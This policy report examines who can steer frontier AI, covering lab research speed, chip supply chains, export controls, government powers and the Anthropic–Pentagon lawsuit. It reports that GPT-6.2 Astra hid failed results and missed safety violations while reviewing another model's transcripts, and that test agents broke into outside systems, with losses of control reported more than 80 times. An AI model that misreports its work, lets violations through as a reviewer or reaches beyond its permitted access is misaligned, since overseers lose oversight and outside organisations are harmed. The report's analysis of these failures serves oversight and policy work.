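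On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. He hoped companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. People may still make every important decision at OpenAI, but even its chief scientist was asking the industry and lawmakers to slow the pace.

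### How fast is the research going?

METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. It studied data on unreleased models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

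Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement on the central question.

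Anthropic also gave the public a more confident estimate of AI's effect on its research than it gave METR. The public version of its August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that exceeding a factor of two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and is the first to judge whether its models have reached it.

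### Can the people in charge rely on what they see?

Executives can use their authority well only if they know what their models are doing. In their November 29 *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell of the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently behaves as its developers intend. They also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety and security techniques would work on more capable systems. This doesn't mean that current models usually disobey, but a developer can't rule it out, and the two directors expect monitoring to get weaker as AI takes over more of the development.

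Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. When the institute asked it to review another model's transcripts containing known safety violations, it missed the violations in 19 percent of cases, and in 51 percent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning. It suspected it was being tested in 85 percent of runs. Companies with thousands of agents will need AI to help check the agents' work, because people can't read everything they produce. A manager who relied on a reviewer like this one could unknowingly approve a dangerous project.

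Anthropic's approach is to measure how well it oversees its agents and have its embedded evaluators monitor the results. In its August risk report, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still support "very low".

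## How much control comes with chips, cloud computing and money?

An AI company needs other companies to supply the chips, the data center and much of the money for a large training run. Some of those suppliers would take years to replace, so they could delay or stop a frontier developer, and the governments that license their exports can hold back a whole country's AI development. Suppliers and governments have much less control over what a developer does with chips it already has.

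### From lithography machine to chip

Making AI chips requires lithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits and took about two decades to develop. ASML needs a Dutch government licence to export them and has never sold one to China. The US government also has influence over these sales because the machines contain American parts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects China to have advanced machines of its own only after 2030.

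TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to make chips that other companies design. Counterpoint Research puts its share of this contract market at 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung second at 6.4 percent. Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, uses a broader definition that includes companies making their own designs, and expects TSMC's share to be 44 percent this year. Neither figure is for AI chips alone, where TSMC is stronger because it makes the main ones for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought out chips of the newest "2-nanometre" class before TSMC did. A customer could move to either company, but it would have to redesign its chip for that company's factory and find spare capacity there. Building another factory takes even longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020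 and began volume production there in late 2024.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Switching among them takes time. Samsung, for example, spent about 18 months getting one version of its HBM through Nvidia's tests. China's CXMT is about two generations behind these three companies.

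Nvidia designs most AI chips. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, put Nvidia's share of the market at over 80 percent early in the year. That probably overstates its lead now, because Google's chips, called TPUs, are catching up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, with as much computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used chip from 2022. At that rate, a year of TPU shipments would equal about a third of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. A developer whose software runs on both kinds of chip can shift work between them within months, but TSMC manufactures both.

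| Step | Leading firms and share | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | Two decades for ASML; after 2030 for China |
| Manufacturing | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6.4% | Four years or more for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all | A year or more to switch, longer for a newcomer |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 80% in early 2026 | Months for developers that already use rival chips, otherwise longer |
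| Data centers | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% of AI compute | Four months to several years for a large site |

### Who has the compute

A chip can be located in one country, belong to a company from a second and run another company's models, so estimates of who has the world's compute depend on whether they count chips by location, owner or user.

Far more AI compute is located in the United States than in any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The UN panel gives slightly higher shares for both countries, but its figures cover only the 500 largest AI supercomputers.

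Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its *AI Chip Owners* describes the method, which starts with chip designers' sales. The researchers convert each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with an H100's, then assign the chips to owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. They run simulations to see how much errors in those inputs could change the result. The estimate excludes smuggled chips.

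OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams presumably rely mostly on their parent companies' chips. No company has close to a majority of the world's advanced compute. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Google has about 15 percent, some of which it uses for other things, and that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent.

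A developer that lost access to its rented data centers would struggle to build replacements quickly. Large sites usually take years, mainly because they need so much electricity, although xAI opened its first Colossus site in about four months in 2024 by moving into an empty factory in Memphis.

### The export rules in force

American export controls follow American technology. Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on American software or equipment at some stage, so Washington requires licences even when a Taiwanese factory makes the chip and a Malaysian data center buys it. The main rules in December 2026 are these:

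- Officials consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, and of equivalent or weaker chips, case by case, under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. IFP, an American think tank, notes that sellers must certify that the exports won't reduce supply to customers in the United States.
- The licence requirement also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they operate, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
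- Since November 19, exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to any data center that they know will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. American companies' own data centers in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

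The last two rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, but its press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department therefore helped write the new chip limits, also led the American side in preparing the AI dialogue with China.

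Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for rented computing at 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted across a data center and any others that work with it as one. That is about 760 H100s, far below the 10,000 or more chips Barnett estimates are needed to train a frontier model. Data centers already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The law firm calls the government's claims about the legal status of these existing arrangements "contestable", so some operators may well challenge them. The rule also dropped a licence category for AI model weights, which the US government had never enforced.

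Congress may go further. A defence bill released on December 8 contains three more chip measures, which are not yet law (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

Part of China's chip shortage is now Beijing's own choice, because chips that America has approved for export also need a Chinese import licence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing approved the first H200 deliveries in August but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October 25, but then stopped shipping them without explaining why. An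 H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have roughly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese ones

Smuggling has weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI compute. Epoch estimated the total in two ways, by adding up alleged diversions from legitimate buyers and by estimating sales on China's grey market. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company.

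The estimate's 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Trade statistics provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Mislabelling could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

It is too early to measure what the November rule has done to Chinese developers, but it has already affected their suppliers. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese companies to do more of their training at home and run finished models on chips abroad.

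Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Its best chip has about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. The tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign supplies that should run down this year. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei partly compensates by wiring hundreds of chips into one system, and it competes better on price. At an assumed $20,000 a chip, a buyer gets about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as from Nvidia, which matters for running trained models.

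### A sevenfold gap in chips, a few months in models

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet Chinese models are close behind American ones. The AI Futures Project expects China to stay three to six months behind, assuming a smaller compute gap of five to one. The best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, so anyone can download a model comparable to the leading American ones after roughly the same delay.

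One explanation is that a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can still give enough compute to a few priority projects, but that its chip shortage limits how many companies can compete, how many models they can train at once and how many users they can serve. American compute is also spread across many companies and uses such as advertising. If China concentrated its chips in one project and the United States did not, China could narrow the gap or even take the lead. American developers also accuse Chinese rivals of training on American models' answers, which would save them some money.

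Export controls therefore seem to restrict the size of China's AI industry more than the quality of its best models. That could change as training runs grow. RAND calculated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of the best chips Huawei had at the time, and a cluster that large is difficult to power and connect. For now the controls delay China by months at most, and some of that delay would exist without them because American companies also have more money and started earlier.

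### Suppliers that own part of their customers

The cloud companies are also among the developers' largest investors. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both have stakes in Anthropic. Some of the money they invest comes back to them as payment for computing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, so its cloud investors have a direct interest in more and larger training runs.

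Owning shares does not necessarily bring a say in decisions. Court filings showed in early 2025 that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seat or right to send a board observer. Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. It could gain customers by limiting Anthropic's supply of computing power, but it would lose the rent Anthropic pays and reduce the value of its own stake.

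AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, and even the largest companies borrow to pay for some of it. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana belongs to a $27 billion joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns 20 percent. Other companies use their chips as collateral. If a borrower defaults, the lender can take the chips, but it will then want to rent them to someone else. Loan terms usually protect repayment and let the borrower decide which models to train.

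Lenders could stop the next round of data centers by refusing to finance it. They would not need to coordinate, because a fall in AI revenue could make them all cautious at once. Shareholders could also demand less spending, though at Alphabet and Meta the founders could outvote them. Neither step would halt frontier training immediately. Epoch AI finds that the top developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, so for a while they could keep growing by outbidding other users for existing chips. Within a few years, as they come to use most of the supply, their growth will depend more directly on how much new capacity investors will finance.

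### Do the suppliers steer AI?

Microsoft's part in Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 is the best evidence that a company supplying money and computing can influence an AI developer. Microsoft influenced who would run OpenAI, but there is little sign that it chose what OpenAI would research. Its influence has since weakened. In October 2025 it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, and OpenAI now has other suppliers. OpenAI also promised that month to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, a sale that Microsoft has reason to protect.

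A cloud company can cut off a customer. Amazon did so to Parler, a social network, in January 2021, saying Parler had failed to remove violent posts. Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with a smaller host. Anthropic could not find hundreds of thousands of chips in a month, so a sudden cut-off would damage it more than it did Parler. But Amazon would have to show that Anthropic had broken its contract, and Google could take over some of the work. If Amazon and Google agreed to refuse service, they would face the same competition law that discourages developers from agreeing to slow down.

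Further up the supply chain, governments usually decide whether to withhold supply. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 because of an American rule, and ASML doesn't sell its EUV machines to China because the Dutch government won't license the sale. These restrictions don't always work. A teardown of Huawei's best 2025 chip found processors that TSMC had made.

The closest example of using chips to steer AI development is an exemption in the November rule. Chinese companies may still rent large amounts of American computing power for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see online, but training advanced models on it requires a licence. The US government is using access to hardware to favour one purpose over another. Enforcement depends on data center operators knowing what their customers run. Private suppliers have so far shown little interest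 in setting similar conditions, such as requiring a particular safety method before they deliver chips.

If every supplier stopped deliveries tomorrow, developers would still have the chips they own or rent, and better algorithms would keep increasing what they could do with those chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and designers have shipped many more since.

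## What can a government make a developer do?

China is the only major AI power that requires developers to pass an official review before they offer a model to the public. The European Commission can order a model off the European market after its release. The US federal government has no general AI law, so it relies on its purchasing power, the courts and emergency statutes written for other purposes. None of the three has a public rule requiring developers to get a licence before training a model.

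| Jurisdiction | Before training | Before release | After harm | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notice of very large models | Documents, tests and risk assessment, but no approval | Restriction, recall, fines up to 3% of sales | Information requests |
| US federal government | Emergency powers, untested for this purpose | No general power | General laws, loss of government contracts | Anthropic's exclusion from defence work |
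| California | A published safety framework | A published report on each model | Incident reports, fines, lawsuits | Suit against OpenAI |
| China | Informal pressure | Security assessment and registration | Corrections, suspension, fines | Registration is routine |
| Britain | None | Tests by consent | Online safety and privacy laws | Investigations under those laws |

### The European Union's new powers

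The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. These developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Heavier duties apply to models that pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, which may be before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

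Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has begun with the mildest of these powers. In October, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had sent information requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation, after their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests that summer. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human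 direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

Formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

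The investigations may fail because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, which happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The lawyers' reading of the exemption is closer to its plain wording. The Commission's best reply is that a company already selling powerful models has a continuing duty to manage their risks, and that a test that reaches the internet by accident is evidence of how well it does so. That reply is stronger if the agents ran on a model that Europeans could already buy. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but legislators had planned trials in mind, so the phrase doesn't easily apply to an accidental escape. If the lawyers are right, a developer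 could keep a dangerous model for its own research and stay largely beyond the Commission's powers.

### American law without a general AI statute

No general federal statute lets an official inspect a training run or block the release of a model. Presidents have mostly used executive orders, which direct federal agencies but can't impose new duties on companies unless a law authorizes it.

President Trump's order of December 2025 dealt mainly with the states. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States that kept such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also asked for a legislative proposal to override those laws. The White House (2026) published the proposal in March as its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence.

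Under the framework, Congress would not create any new federal body to write AI rules. It would also bar states from regulating AI development. The stated reason is that development crosses state lines and affects national security. States could still enforce general laws that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children. The framework was still a proposal in July. If Congress passed it in that form, it would remove the main state rules on frontier developers and leave no federal regulator to write new ones.

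California's SB 53 would probably be the law most affected. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which gives California some information about models the public never sees. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

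The law's definition of a critical incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in by AI agents might therefore not qualify if it hurt nobody, even if the agents stole data. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

### Emergency powers

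The strongest federal power over a developer may come from the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work, and it lets the government allocate materials and facilities. The Biden administration used the Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report large training runs, under an order that Trump later revoked. A president might try to use the allocation power to take computing away from a training run.

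A developer would have good grounds to challenge a presidential order to stop production in court. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Defense Production Act supplies some of the authority Truman lacked, but Congress wrote it to get production going. A judge might doubt that it lets a president stop production because the product is dangerous.

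The Act may not work well for changing a model's terms of use either. Its regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms.

### Registration and informal direction in China

China's main rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a service that could influence opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials test the model themselves and can hold up the registration, so registration works as a form of approval. Several hundred services had registered by late 2025.

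A 2024 technical document from a Chinese standards committee describes the assessment. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of questions it should not answer. Staff also check a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data by hand. The list of unacceptable content starts with material that threatens the political system and also covers discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of personal rights. A model that is good at breaking into computers could pass this assessment.

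The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. As written, this exemption leaves much the same gap as in Europe. After a violation, the regulator can order corrections, suspend the service or impose fines under other laws.

Chinese officials also use informal pressure, which can affect how developers train their models. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Persistent technical problems delayed the model and led DeepSeek to return to Nvidia's chips for training. If the report is right, officials temporarily redirected a frontier project without a written rule.

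### Britain

Britain has no dedicated AI law, and its AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only if developers cooperate. Regulators can still act under older laws. In January 2026 the communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images people had made with xAI's model Grok. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation of xAI the same week (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok*, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue for failing to protect users from harmful content, but this power gives it little say over how a developer trains or tests a model.

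### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how much pressure the US government could put on a developer that refused its terms. Defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under a usage policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and thought existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

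*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) describe what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he may declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it |
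| February 26 | Amodei publicly refuses |
| February 27 | Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| March 3–4 | The department formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 9 | Anthropic goes to court in California and Washington |
| March 26 | The California court suspends one designation |
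| April 8 | The Washington court refuses to suspend another |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief to the Washington court that there were two cases because the department had used two statutes. Congress passed the statute at issue in California to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a risk, and that the statute gave Hegseth no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand.

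Lin relied heavily on the government's own conduct. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. On March 4, the day after the department's formal decision, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Agencies later discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

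The Washington judges gave the department more deference. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges had refused to suspend the designation in April, reluctant to manage the department's AI supply during a war.

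The two rulings conflict less on the technology than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. But Anthropic still designs the next model, and the department's tests might miss a hidden tendency to refuse certain tasks. That argument applies to every developer, however, so it can't explain why the Pentagon singled out the one that had criticised it.

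The Pentagon can now remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but it cannot stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated business. Judge Lin ruled against the ban at other agencies. Neither result is final. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling. Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. By November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

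The government never used the Defense Production Act and never got Anthropic to drop its two limits, but it could still have done the company serious harm. Anthropic gave evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller developer might have given in. The Pentagon could also buy from another developer, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

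Anthropic had less control over the Pentagon's use of its model than the argument over a "veto" suggested. Its two limits existed only in a contract, and the company could not see the department's prompts or block a forbidden use. If the department had quietly broken the terms, Anthropic might never have found out. A developer that delivers a model to a government's own systems gives up most of its effective control over that copy.

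### The response to runaway agents

The 2026 incidents were a different kind of test because the companies had not meant to defy anyone. OpenAI's agents had also reached websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. The White House responded that month mainly with the voluntary accord with the companies. Trump also said the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with any regulatory issues.

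Prosecutors would have a hard case, because the main federal anti-hacking law generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and a company can say that it never intended what its agents did. A civil case would be easier, because a state can argue that the company misled people or created a danger to the public.

State attorneys general took that route. A coalition demanded answers from OpenAI about its testing, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could already hold OpenAI to the terms of its 2025 restructuring. By early September he was also investigating the company over the Hugging Face breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which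 cited Politico.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous and of deceiving the public about its safeguards. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little beyond public information and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives the legal grounds as unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which is specific to AI. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

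California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. It could be far larger if a court counted every customer the company misled. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up its profits from the disputed practices and to change them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The order to change them would matter most, because a judge could then set conditions on how OpenAI tests unreleased models, which no American regulator can do now.

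The deception claim also gives some legal force to promises that companies call voluntary, because consumer law can punish a developer for describing its safeguards falsely. One drawback is that a company that promises less is harder to sue.

The proposed federal framework would probably still allow the deception claim, because it preserves general consumer laws. But OpenAI could argue that a court order about testing amounts to state regulation of AI development, which the framework would forbid.

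Other state cases concern products already in use. Boone reports that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT before California brought its case. Florida filed the first of these suits in June, accusing OpenAI and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks to the public, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

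AI developers may write the incident-reporting rules themselves. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint standards authority since July and aim to launch it by early 2027. One of its tasks would be to define how developers report incidents.

### Who can stop a release?

China can block a release at home before it happens, while the EU can only take a model off its own market, which it has not yet done. Developers can also choose to stay out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld its new image-reading models from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. When a model is unavailable in Europe, users there may be safer or may just miss out on it, but training continues in California.

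American authorities can mostly act only after something has gone wrong. This is a political choice, because Congress could require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. Most frontier developers have their headquarters, staff and much of their computing in the United States, so they would find it very hard to move out of reach. The United States also has some influence over foreign developers through export controls on chips.

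Most other governments, Britain's included, depend on models that American or Chinese companies build. They can still restrict a service inside their borders. Italy's privacy regulator restricted ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. These were real concessions in how OpenAI served Italians, but they did not affect what it trained next.

Australia had less influence when an OpenAI agent got into the portal of Medicare, the country's public health system, in June 2026. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox.

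## Why has no common plan emerged?

Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser under Barack Obama, describes a circle of excuses in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026). AI executives say only the government can slow them down. The government says the market will set the pace, and investors keep investing because they believe it will somehow work out. Companies and officials also say they couldn't stop even if they wanted to, because of the race with China.

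Rhodes calls this powerlessness "an illusion". He argues that governments could require companies to run standard safety tests before release and report worrying incidents, and that if governments won't, companies should agree on a pause or a large slowdown. He complained that even Amodei kept issuing warnings "without changing course". Anthropic has since delayed its next training run, which supports his point that a company can slow down when it chooses to.

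A company or government that holds back its own work can't make the whole field safer if its rivals carry on. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Slowing down is the kind of choice studied in game theory, because whether anyone in either race gains by it depends on what they expect their rivals to do.

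### To slow or to race

Suppose two developers, North and South, must each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for them.

| | South slows | South races |
|---|---|---|
| **North slows** | North 3, South 3 | North 1, South 4 |
| **North races** | North 4, South 1 | North 2, South 2 |

If South slows, North gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If South races, North gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for North in both cases, and the same is true for South, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking it.

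A penalty can help if it removes the gain from racing. Racing brings 1 extra point whatever the rival does, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must be at least 1. The penalty has to be 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 if they catch one in ten. California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation looks small by this measure. A developer that earned $1 billion by breaking its safety framework would still profit even if the state caught it every time, unless a court counted a thousand violations. Legislators could raise the penalty for companies, but no authority can fine the United States or China. Each would have to punish the other, for instance by withholding chips or going back to racing.

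The game also changes if racing alone yields less, say 2.5 instead of 4, because a rushed model might escape control and harm its own developer. North now does best by slowing if South slows (3 rather than 2.5) and by racing if South races (2 rather than 1). This is a stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma or coordination game. Both developers would prefer that they both slow down, but each needs to be confident that the other will.

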